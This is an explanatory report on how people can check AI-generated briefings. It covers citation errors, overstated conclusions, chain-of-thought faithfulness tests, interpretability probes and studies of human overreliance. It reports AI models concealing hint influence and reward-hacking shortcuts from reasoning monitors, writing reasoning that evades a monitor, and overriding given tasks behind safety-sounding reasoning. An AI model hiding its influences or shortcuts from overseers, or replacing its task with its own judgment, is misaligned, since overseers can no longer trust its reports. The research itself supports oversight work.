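Magesh and colleagues put just over 200 questions to three legal tools in the first half of 2024 and reviewed the answers by hand. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, although they search databases of real cases, which should make invented sources rare. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Its Lexis+ AI performed best, giving accurate and properly sourced answers to 65% of the questions.

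LexisNexis's promise could be true in a narrow sense, because a link can lead to a real case that doesn't support the answer. When someone asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real case whose opinion another judge had written. In another answer, it gave a legal standard that the Supreme Court had already overturned and cited a valid case that described that standard. A quick look at the case would have seemed to confirm the answer.

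Magesh and colleagues consider misused cases potentially more dangerous than invented ones. A lawyer can discover that a case is invented by searching for it, but to catch a misused case the lawyer has to read it, know whether it still applies and compare it with the claim. The percentages are now too old to guide a purchase, and LexisNexis had released a new version of its tool before the paper came out.

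### Conclusions stronger than the evidence

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, measured a subtler problem in October 2026, using much newer models. They call it smoothing when a report draws a conclusion from several sources that is stronger than the evidence, even if each fact has a good citation. For example, the briefing might cite one source for 12% growth in online sales, another for flat sales in shops and a third for a decline in the north, then conclude that the market is growing strongly.

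One AI agent searched a report's cited documents for evidence supporting each main conclusion, and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A language model then scored how much the conclusion overstated the evidence, from 1 (not at all) to 5. On the largest of four sets of questions, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more, meaning materially stronger than the evidence, was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Every system's share was at least 22% on all four sets.

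These rates may be too high. A person who scored a sample of 73 conclusions without knowing which system had written them agreed with only 62% of the model's scores of 3 or more. But two human scorers also disagreed fairly often, because it isn't always clear how much caution a sentence needs. Severe cases were much rarer for most of the commercial systems. They made up 2% of Sol's conclusions on the largest set, but 35% of Gemini's.

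Recurring overstatements included turning a finding about one setting into a general rule and turning several separate findings into an untested claim about their combined effect. Asking which of two options was more promising seemed to make overstatement worse, perhaps because it leads the model to pick one and drop the qualifications. A manager who asks "which of these two markets should we enter?" may therefore get a more one-sided briefing than one who asks for the evidence on each.

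The models opened few of the pages they cited (19% for Luna and 2% for Sonnet 5) and otherwise relied on what the search tool returned. For Luna, this was typically an extract of about 585 characters, which can easily leave out a caveat further down the page.

Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full text of the cited documents and instructed them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either measure alone helped much less. An organisation could do the same by collecting the sources before asking for the briefing.

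### Claims without a citation

Some sentences need no source, such as one that introduces the next page. When a claim that needs a source has none, readers may suspect that the model made the claim up. But the model may have had a good source and not cited it.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, August 2026) examines source citations in three open deep research systems. In these systems, some AI agents search and take notes, and another, the orchestrator, assembles the final report. The researchers compared what each agent wrote with what it had received. They called a sentence a hallucination only if the agent's input didn't support it. Otherwise the fault lay in the citations, as when the agent relied on a note that had no source, left out the source it had, or cited only one of the two sources a sentence needed.

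In the AI-Q system, the orchestrator introduced 85% of the errors in the final reports. About 31% of its errors were hallucinations and the rest were citation mistakes. So most of the faulty sentences matched information the orchestrator had received, and a reviewer with access to the agents' notes might be able to find the source.

Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sentences, while an AI-Q agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%. When Hirsch and colleagues replaced the notes with extracts from the original pages and told the orchestrator to avoid uncited information, the share of claims with adequate citations rose by about five percentage points. The study covered only 20 questions, and its automatic verdicts matched human verdicts for 76% of 50 sentences.

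### What a citation saves

A citation saves the reviewer from searching for a source. Suppose it takes 12 minutes to find reliable evidence for a claim without a citation, but four minutes to open a cited page and find the relevant passage. Checking the 40 claims in the briefing would then take two hours and 40 minutes with perfect citations, instead of eight hours with none.

How long the check takes depends heavily on the quality of the citations, because each failed citation adds 12 minutes while the reviewer looks for another source. If 77% of the citations support their claims, as for Claude Opus 4.5, about nine fail and the check takes roughly four and a half hours. At GPT-5.4's 48%, about 21 fail and it takes almost seven hours. The citations probably save more time than this, since both percentages are likely to undercount support.

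The form of a citation also affects how easily a reviewer can check it. A page number saves the reviewer from reading a 60-page report, and a program can instantly confirm that a quoted passage appears in the source. EBU lists paywalls, sources in another language and links to a website's home page among the obstacles to verifying an answer.

All of these times assume that someone opens the sources. A manager who approves the briefing after a link checker finds 40 working links has confirmed only that the 40 pages exist, and the two false claims may have working links too.

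## Explanations of how an answer was produced

The manager might ask the model how it arrived at the 12%, or read the chain of thought it wrote before the briefing, instead of opening 40 sources. Either explanation can convince a reader without describing what the model actually did.

### Plausible, faithful and correct

Plausibility is whether an explanation convinces its reader. Faithfulness is whether it describes what actually produced the answer. An explanation can have either property without the other, and the answer can be right or wrong in every case. Suppose sales in the market really grew by 8%, as the trade association's report says:

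- The model answers 12% and explains that it took the figure from the association's report. In fact it never opened the report and generated the figure from patterns in its training text. The explanation is plausible, but it is unfaithful and the answer is wrong.
- The model answers 12% and explains that it repeated a number from earlier in the prompt, where 12 was the company's number of branches. That is exactly what happened, so the explanation is faithful, but nobody would accept it as a reason and the answer is wrong.
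- The model copies 8% from the report but explains that it averaged 5% and 9%. The average of those is 7%, so the explanation is implausible as well as unfaithful, yet the answer is correct.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) adds utility, which is whether an explanation helps people with their task, such as making a more accurate decision. Sun studies chains of thought, free-text reasons and highlights, which mark the words in the prompt that mattered most to the answer. Researchers can measure plausibility by asking readers, but to measure faithfulness they have to interfere with the model and see what changes. One way to produce highlights, for example, is to delete words from the prompt one at a time and record how much the output changes.

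### The hint test

The most common test of faithfulness in chains of thought uses a hint. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, for example about chemistry, and record its answer. They then ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the answer switches to B, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. If the hint changes 30 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 21, the model scores 70%. In the other nine, the reasoning may justify B using chemistry alone.

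As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that cues of this kind regularly influenced models whose explanations never mentioned them. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a reviewer can't assume that a long explanation includes everything that influenced the answer.

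Young ran the test on 12 newer or comparable open-weight models, using 498 questions. The hints included an endorsement by a Stanford professor, a claim that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation, and an answer key supposedly obtained through unauthorised access. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases that Young could score. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the models' scores ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with an overall score of 69.7%. Larger models did not consistently score higher than smaller ones.

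A second scoring method gave 82.6% overall. It first searched for keywords such as "professor" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. The table shows how much the results for five of the models depend on the scoring method. Its last column combines the first two to estimate how often a hint changed the answer without being mentioned.

| Model | Hint changed the answer | Reasoning mentioned it (Claude Sonnet 4) | Reasoning mentioned it (keywords and panel) | Changed without mention |
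|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.6% | 68.3% | 98.9% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 74.8% | 94.8% | 10% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 34.0% | 81.0% | 71.9% | 6% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 22.4% | 39.7% | 37.1% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.2% | 73.1% | 91.2% | 5% |

Qwen3.5-27B gets a near-perfect score by one method and an unremarkable one by the other. This may be partly because the keyword method accepts any mention of the hint, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. Reasoning that mentions the professor's view, claims to set it aside and then agrees with the professor would pass the keyword test but might fail with the judge. Young compared the two methods with each other but not with human verdicts, so it is hard to know which is more accurate.

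The models also rank differently in the last column than on the headline scores. Seed-1.6-Flash mentioned hints far less often than Qwen3.5-27B, but it also followed them half as often, so the two models followed a hint without mentioning it about equally often.

The wording of the hints matters too. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of a mention and possible changes to the model in between, so the two scores don't show that reasoning has become more faithful. The kind of hint also made a large difference within Young's test. Models mentioned the stolen answer key in 79% of the cases where it changed their answer, but their own supposed earlier answer in only 36%.

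Many users see only the final answer, which reveals much less than the chain of thought. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for keywords separately in the reasoning and the answers from the same experiment. In the 10,506 cases where a model followed the hint, it mentioned the hint in both places 32.4% of the time, only in the reasoning 55.4% of the time, and in neither 11.8% of the time. The gap was widest for GPT-OSS-120B, which mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Keywords are a crude measure, since words like "source" and "evaluation" can appear for other reasons, but such matches are unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

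Prompts written at work often hint at which answer would be welcome, as when an analyst writes "the board is keen to enter this market". If that sentence makes the model's briefing more favourable to entry, the chain of thought may show its influence, but the briefing itself probably won't.

### What a mention leaves open

A good score on a hint test is limited evidence of faithfulness, because the test covers only influences that researchers thought to insert and the model may rely on others. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) makes this objection and proposes a more general standard. Under this standard, reasoning is faithful when information from the prompt reaches the answer through the written steps, and unfaithful when some of that information bypasses them.

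The test also does not measure accuracy. The instructions in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) require the judge to award the point for acknowledging the hint even if the response is incorrect or incomplete.

Sometimes a model's reasoning looks respectable but leaves out something that only a reader with the original prompt would notice. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined cases in which models overrode the task they had been given. GPT-4o's reasoning typically covered the document's structure and never mentioned the override. Claude's often read like a responsible safety assessment, but that assessment had replaced the task. An auditor who receives the chain of thought without the prompt could easily approve it.

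Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, used a different test, which needs no hint. They removed one sentence at a time from a model's reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. Across 486 medical questions, removing any single step changed the answer of Claude Opus 4.6-R less than 2% of the time. In one of their examples, a model diagnoses a 61-year-old man who has developed kidney injury after a heart procedure, and one of its 11 steps cites a raised count of a type of white blood cell. A doctor would assume that this finding supported the diagnosis, but the model's answer may not have depended on it.

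Other models behaved differently. For OpenAI's o4-mini, removing a step changed the answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of a set of maths problems when it had to answer directly and 96% when it could write out steps, yet removing any one step almost never changed the answer. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that a user can trust such a model's answers but not its explanations.

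That conclusion may go too far. Reasoning often repeats itself, and a capable model can fill in a missing step. Similarly, a jury that relied on three witnesses might have reached the same verdict without one of them. The test can therefore show that an answer depended on a sentence, but an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model made no use of the sentence.

Asking a model to justify its steps may lengthen its explanation without making its answer depend much more on those steps. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, the average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6, but the share of steps whose removal changed the answer rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

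### When the model needs its reasoning

The usual objection to these findings is that hints are so easy to use that a model can follow one, such as a professor's suggestion, without writing anything down. But when a task is too hard to do without intermediate results, the model has to write them down to use them. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes in its discussion of experiments at Google DeepMind that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task.

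Basu and Chakraborty found that when a film review pointed clearly one way, removing a step of Claude's reasoning changed its verdict 3% of the time. When the review had conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, the figure was 35%. It also rose for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 8% to 28%, and for GPT-OSS-120B, from 18% to 30%. The blogger thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's newest model can often write reasoning that gets past a monitor, but that doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks.

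For the briefing, this suggests giving the model's explanations more weight for some claims than for others. If the model estimated the size of a market by combining figures for 12 regions, its written calculation probably contributed a lot to the result. If it recalled a competitor's founding date, it could easily have produced any reasons it gives after it had the answer.

Fewer tasks now require models to write out their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control what they write in one. Models that predict text better also reason better without written steps, as do models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over the chain of thought. OpenAI calls these two measures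 imperfect proxies but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

Design changes of this sort may already have reached products. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth". This generally means running data through some of the model's layers repeatedly before it writes a token, so more of the computation happens outside the text.

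### Measuring what each step does

Even when the reasoning as a whole matters, a reviewer has to know which parts matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much individual steps matter and then tested whether a reader could tell from the text.

Their method takes advantage of the randomness in how models write. They stop a finished chain of thought at a given step, have the model continue from there 50 times, and count how many continuations end in the same final answer as the original. They repeat this one step later. The difference is the step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

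advantage = P(same final answer, continuing after the step) − P(same final answer, continuing from just before it).

In one chain of thought on a competition geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. It first wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and said it would check again. Some 85 steps later it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". Both remarks read like careful checking, but the first had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94% because it uncovered a wrong sign in the position of one point.

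Fifty continuations give a noisy estimate, so Du and colleagues looked for lasting shifts along the whole chain. They called a step consequential only if they were at least 95% sure that it had changed the probability by more than ten percentage points. Such steps were rare, making up 1.8% of the steps written by the smallest model with its thinking mode off and even less with it on.

Language models that read the reasoning were poor at identifying the consequential steps. The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Du and colleagues then trained judges for this task and examined the 0.5% of steps that each ranked highest. In chains that ended in a wrong answer, 55% to 60% of these steps were consequential, close to the attainable maximum of about 62%. In chains that ended in a correct answer, only 8% to 16% were consequential, although about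 72% was attainable.

Part of that difference may be an artefact. Wrong answers often appeared suddenly in the step that announced them, and a judge can learn to flag the step that states the answer. But a reviewer would most like to find the key steps behind correct answers, because those are the steps worth checking before anyone relies on the result.

A model may produce much of its reasoning after it has effectively solved the problem. With its thinking mode on, the smallest model was more likely than not to reach the correct answer from the first step onwards in 61% of its responses, compared with 24% with the mode off. The chain of thought in those responses may read like a gradual discovery even though the model was already likely to succeed when it began.

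Du and colleagues also combined their measure with a hint test, using 100 real-life stories in which the model had to decide whether the narrator was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the responses contained at least one consequential step. With a hint, the figure fell to 15%, because the model's verdict was usually settled from the start. Steps that mentioned the hint could be just as inconsequential as the rest, so a model can pass the hint test by mentioning the hint in a step that did not affect its answer.

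These models were small, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The judges were also fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so a leading model might do better. A step with an advantage of zero can still be useful. If a model would always work out a subtotal correctly, writing it down won't change the odds of a correct total, even though the total depends on it. Still, if models that can write and check such solutions can't tell which steps changed the odds, a manager skimming a few hundred lines of reasoning probably can't either.

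### A penalty that taught a model to leave things out

A supplier can also make reasoning less faithful by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) analyses a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here is a way of scoring well without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem.

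*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a passage reporting that, over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in a model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Anyone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have thought that the model's behaviour had improved.

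Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty had suppressed them. The run was small and was not used in any product, so its percentages don't describe the Gemini models that Google sells. Thezvi quotes Google as saying that it avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning and urges other developers to keep reasoning transparent. Customers can't inspect a supplier's training runs, but they can at least ask whether the supplier rewards or penalises what its models write in their chains of thought.

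### Reading a model's internals

A model's explanation of its own answer may be unreliable, but researchers can also study the calculations that produced the answer. As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token at every layer. Researchers use three main tools to interpret these activations.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the activations. To build one that detects false statements, researchers run the model on, say, 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements, save the activations and fit a formula such as

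p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about truth. It doesn't show that the model used that information when it wrote its answer.

Learned features are recurring patterns in the activations. Researchers train a second network to express each list of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a very large collection. They then look at the passages in which a pattern is active and label it, for example as "numbers ending in 5". The labels are people's interpretations, and some patterns are active for several unrelated things.

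An attribution graph connects the features active on one prompt and estimates how much each contributed to the others and to the output. Researchers can test the graph by suppressing a feature and checking whether the answer changes as predicted.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel routes. One estimated the sum, and the other determined the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave the correct answer, 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. This explanation was plausible but did not describe what the model had done. Presumably the model had learned to explain addition from people's explanations,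 but had learned to add in some other way.

Attribution graphs also have large gaps. Lindsey and colleagues reported that they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A graph describes a simplified replacement for the model and misses part of the computation. It could take a specialist hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. Explaining the 40 claims in the briefing this way, at several hours each, would take weeks, whereas looking them up would take a day.

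### Internal signs of a hallucination

A warning that a claim may be invented would be more useful to a reviewer than a full account of where the claim came from. The Anthropic study found part of a mechanism that could supply such a warning. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features associated with declining to answer were active by default, and features that respond to familiar names suppressed them. When the researchers asked about Michael Batkin, a name they had made up, the model responded that it didn't know him. When they artificially activated the features for a known answer, it responded that he played chess. Hallucinations may therefore arise when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model has little other information about whoever or whatever it refers to. This might happen with a minor competitor that has a well-known name.

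A more direct method is to train probes that flag invented names, dates and citations while a model is writing, as Obeso, Arditi and colleagues did in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025). On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, their probes reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, which requires many extra samples. A tool built this way could underline doubtful details in a briefing as it appeared, with almost no extra computation.

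However, a probe may not work as well on material unlike its training examples. Orgad and colleagues, in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), found that error-detecting probes trained on one type of question often failed on another. A probe that is good at spotting invented court cases may miss wrong growth rates. Like repeated sampling, a probe may also miss an error that the model learned from its training text, such as an outdated turnover figure.

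By late 2026 the leading developers were running probes on their own systems, mostly to detect misuse and misbehaviour rather than errors such as a wrong figure in a market briefing. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), activation probes are the first layer of its internal monitoring for misaligned behaviour, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, further automated investigation and then a human response. Thezvi lists probes among the safeguards that Google runs while its models generate answers, alongside text classifiers and monitors that read the chain of thought. Customers of closed models generally can't access the activations to build a detector of their own.

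### What an auditor could do now

An auditor with ordinary access to a commercial product can still run a version of the hint test. Suppose the auditor takes 50 past requests for briefings and runs each twice in neutral wording, then once more with the added sentence "the board is keen to enter this market". If the two neutral runs give different recommendations in five cases, but the run with the added sentence differs from a neutral run in 20, the sentence is probably influencing the advice. The test compares only outputs, so its result doesn't depend on the reasons the model gives. The company could then tell employees to leave the board's preferences out of their prompts.

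If the product shows its chain of thought, the auditor should ask employees to save it together with the full prompt, since neither is much use alone. Searching the saved reasoning for phrases like "the user wants" would catch some cases of undue influence. Finding no such phrases would be weak evidence that there was no undue influence, because the models in Young's tests followed many hints without mentioning them. If the system accepts edited reasoning, the auditor could also run Basu and Chakraborty's removal test, which cost them one or two dollars per model and task.

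An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has more options because it can read the model's activations. It could train a probe on claims that its employees have already checked, then compare the probe with the model's stated confidence on a new set. If only 100 of 2,000 checked claims are false, the probe will have few errors to learn from, and the result may not justify hiring someone to build it. Attribution graphs are suitable for a specialist investigating a serious recurring error, but not for approving documents.

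### Faithful explanations of wrong answers

Even if every explanation were faithful, the manager would know why the model gave each answer but not whether it was right. For example, a model might estimate a market at €24 million by multiplying 2 million households by a purchase rate of 3% and an average spend of €400 a year per buyer, and its explanation might describe that calculation accurately. The arithmetic is correct, but the 3% comes from a neighbouring country. The local rate is 1.5%, so the true market size is €12 million, half the model's estimate.

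The explanation is still far more useful than the €24 million figure alone, because the manager can look up the three inputs separately, and someone who knows the local market may notice immediately that the 3% looks wrong. A faithful explanation also helps when the problem is the reason behind an answer, as when a recommendation is based on what the board hoped to hear. If the same mistake appears in several briefings, knowing where it came from lets the company fix the prompt or the source instead of correcting each document.

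An explanation of how a model produced an answer helps much less when the model has recalled a fact. If the model explains that its figure for a competitor's turnover resembles one in its training data, that may be a faithful account of how it produced the figure, but it gives the manager nothing to check.

An unfaithful explanation can still be enough to check an answer when its argument is sound. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 described carrying the 1. The model did not do this, but anyone who follows the steps described can confirm that the answer is 95.

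## How people check AI output

Explanations, citations and confidence figures help only if someone uses them. The manager has to open the trade association's report, notice that it says 8% and not 12%, and reject the claim. Researchers have used experiments, recordings of people at work, surveys and interviews to study whether people do this.

### Reliance and trust

Reliance means acting on an AI output, for example by copying a growth rate into a board paper. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance.

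| | The person accepts the output | The person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| The AI is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

*From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measures overreliance as the share of an AI's wrong answers that a person accepts, and underreliance as the share of its right answers that the person rejects. A manager who approves the whole 40-claim briefing accepts both false claims, so overreliance is 100% and underreliance is zero. If the two false claims are among the ten market estimates and the manager strikes out all ten, overreliance is zero, but the manager also rejects eight of the 38 true claims, so underreliance is 21%.

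Trust is an attitude, and reliance is observable behaviour. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, note that trust may lead to reliance, but people also rely on systems they distrust. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, observed 16 academic researchers using language models. Nine said they did not trust the models but used them because they were useful.

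Experimenters usually count agreement with the AI as reliance. This can overstate reliance, because a person may already have held the same wrong belief. Li and colleagues allowed for this by having one group work without the AI and counting how often that group's answers matched the AI's mistakes.

### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, report a preregistered experiment, whose hypotheses and analysis they fixed in advance. In August 2024, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI system. They did not know that half of Theta's answers were wrong.

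Some answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither. The explanations gave reasons to believe the answer and were not presented as accounts of how the system had produced it. Participants could open the sources, but Kim and colleagues asked them not to search the web. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
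|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by about five. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by six points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by ten. The six-point rise was not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two effects was. When an answer had both an explanation and sources, the explanation cancelled most of the sources' protection against wrong answers.

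The comparison between rows in the table is more useful than the overall levels, which don't apply to other questions. Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer correctly unaided, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible than the right one.

Which row is best depends on how often the AI is right. At Theta's 50%, people gave slightly more correct answers with sources alone (53%) than with sources and an explanation (52%). If the same acceptance rates held for a system that is right 95% of the time, people would be correct 71% of the time with sources alone and 77% with both, because most of their mistakes would come from rejecting right answers. They would also accept slightly more wrong answers with both (3.8 in every 100 answers, compared with 3.4), so an organisation for which one accepted error is very harmful might still prefer to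 leave the explanation out. In practice, people who found a system to be nearly always right would probably accept more of its answers, right and wrong.

Of the 308 participants, 189 opened no sources in the four questions that offered them, and 45 opened at least one in all four. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. They also spent about twice as long on each question, so they may have been more careful in general. They still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time when Theta was wrong, although the links were real and mostly accurate. Links in commercial products often fail to support the claims they accompany, so the benefit of opening sources may be smaller outside the experiment.

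Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One explanation from Theta put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share just under half. Participants still accepted these answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the gap.

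Asking the AI more questions did not help much either. In an earlier, smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people answered questions using ChatGPT, then tried again with follow-up prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". They kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

### Comments from a second AI

Unlike Kim's participants, who had little information beyond Theta's answers, the participants in Li and colleagues' experiments could examine the evidence themselves. They read a short profile of a person and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year or, in a second task, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. A conventional prediction model recommended answers, which were right 76% of the time for income and 62% for reoffending.

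One group saw only the recommendation. Two others also saw GPT-4's comments on each feature of the profile, such as that ten years of education made a high income less likely. One of these two groups saw all the comments at once, and the other saw them one at a time in random order. Among 284 participants, the comments did not significantly change accuracy, overreliance or underreliance. Li and colleagues suggest that the full set was too much to take in, and that a random order could leave out the most important comment.

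They then built an adaptive version that chose which comments to show. They used data from the first experiment to model how each comment shifted people's decisions. For each profile, they calculated a target answer by combining the recommendation with a prediction of what people would decide unaided. Such combinations tend to be more accurate than the recommendation or the prediction alone. The software showed the comments most likely to move the participant towards the target, and stopped when another comment was unlikely to help. On the income task, 64% of the comments it chose supported the recommendation when the target matched it, compared with 11% when the target differed.

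In a new experiment with 844 participants, the adaptive version significantly reduced overreliance on both tasks, compared with the recommendation alone and with every other way of presenting the comments. Participants also read fewer comments. On the income task, they read about three per profile instead of five. Compared with the recommendation alone, accuracy improved significantly on the income task but not on the reoffending task, and underreliance hardly changed.

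These participants may not have become better at checking, because the software had worked out a probable answer and selected the evidence that would lead them to it. Li and colleagues warn that someone could use the same method to steer people towards a biased decision. The method also requires a target that is more accurate than the AI's recommendation. If a company already had a more accurate figure for the size of a market, it could simply use that figure.

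### Planted errors

Experiments that give people one AI answer per question miss much of what happens when someone spends a quarter of an hour writing with an AI. Liu and colleagues instructed a version of GPT-4 to make particular mistakes and defend them if challenged, then gave it to 77 people from two universities. The participants ranked items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The planted errors included wrong admission prices and a statement that sneezing flushes out "cells" instead of the article's "particulates". For the summary and the trip, the researchers measured overreliance as the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's final work.

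Software recorded every click, scroll, copy and paste. A program then grouped similar stretches of activity, each between 10 and 60 seconds long, and Liu and colleagues looked for groups that were typical of people with high or low overreliance. They describe five patterns:

- **Copying:** In the trip task, people with high overreliance pasted five or six long passages a minute and rarely edited them. Those with low overreliance pasted one to three and sometimes revised the text afterwards.
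- **Reading the task:** People with low overreliance often began by reading the instructions or the article, without consulting the AI.
- **Going back to the AI:** In the ranking task, people with high overreliance returned to the AI's answer before placing each item. Others read it once and then ranked the items themselves.
- **Editing:** In the summary task, people with low overreliance changed specific words and sentences, while those with high overreliance scrolled to prominent places and pasted long blocks.
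- **Hesitating:** A group of nine people with high overreliance paused for a long time, then typed a question to the AI and accepted its reply.

The last pattern shows that people can doubt an answer and still miss the error when they take their question back to the AI that made it. This AI was instructed to defend its answers, whereas many real products back down when users challenge them. Neither response shows whether the user or the AI is right.

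Some habits in the logs were correlated with overreliance but may not have caused it. For example, someone in a hurry may paste a lot and also miss errors, in which case limiting pasting would achieve little. The participants also had to use the AI and had only 15 minutes for each task.

A company could plant errors in AI output to estimate how many errors its reviewers miss. Suppose it adds ten false figures to a batch of generated reports, and reviewers find six of them along with nine real errors. If the real errors are about as easy to spot as the planted ones, reviewers found roughly 60% of them, so the batch contained about 15 real errors and about six remain. The estimate will be too low if the planted errors are more obvious than the real ones. Someone also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before anyone uses the reports.

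### Hedges, warnings and first guesses

A product can also show readers where its output is uncertain. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which confident wording made people rely on an AI more. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), citations and a structured layout can give a similar impression of authority. Expressions of doubt might therefore reduce overreliance. Kim and colleagues summarise several experiments that highlighted uncertain passages or added phrases of doubt, but report that only some kinds helped people judge when to rely on the AI.

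A hedge can put readers off true claims as well as false ones. Suppose the phrase "I'm not certain" makes readers reject one in five of the claims they would otherwise accept, and the model attaches it to one of the briefing's two false claims and to eight of the 38 true ones. On average, readers will reject 0.2 more false claims and 1.6 more true ones. The hedge does harm only if readers reject hedged claims without checking them. It still helps them choose what to check first, since one in nine of the hedged claims is false, compared with one in 31 of the others.

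Many AI products always display a warning about possible mistakes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, had Americans mark the words they liked or found helpful in sample notices. "Verify the results" got about four favourable marks for each unfavourable one, compared with 1.5 for "AI can make mistakes". Most respondents already knew that AI makes mistakes, and some wanted to know how to check its output quickly. The exercise measured what people liked to read, and a popular notice may not lead anyone to check more.

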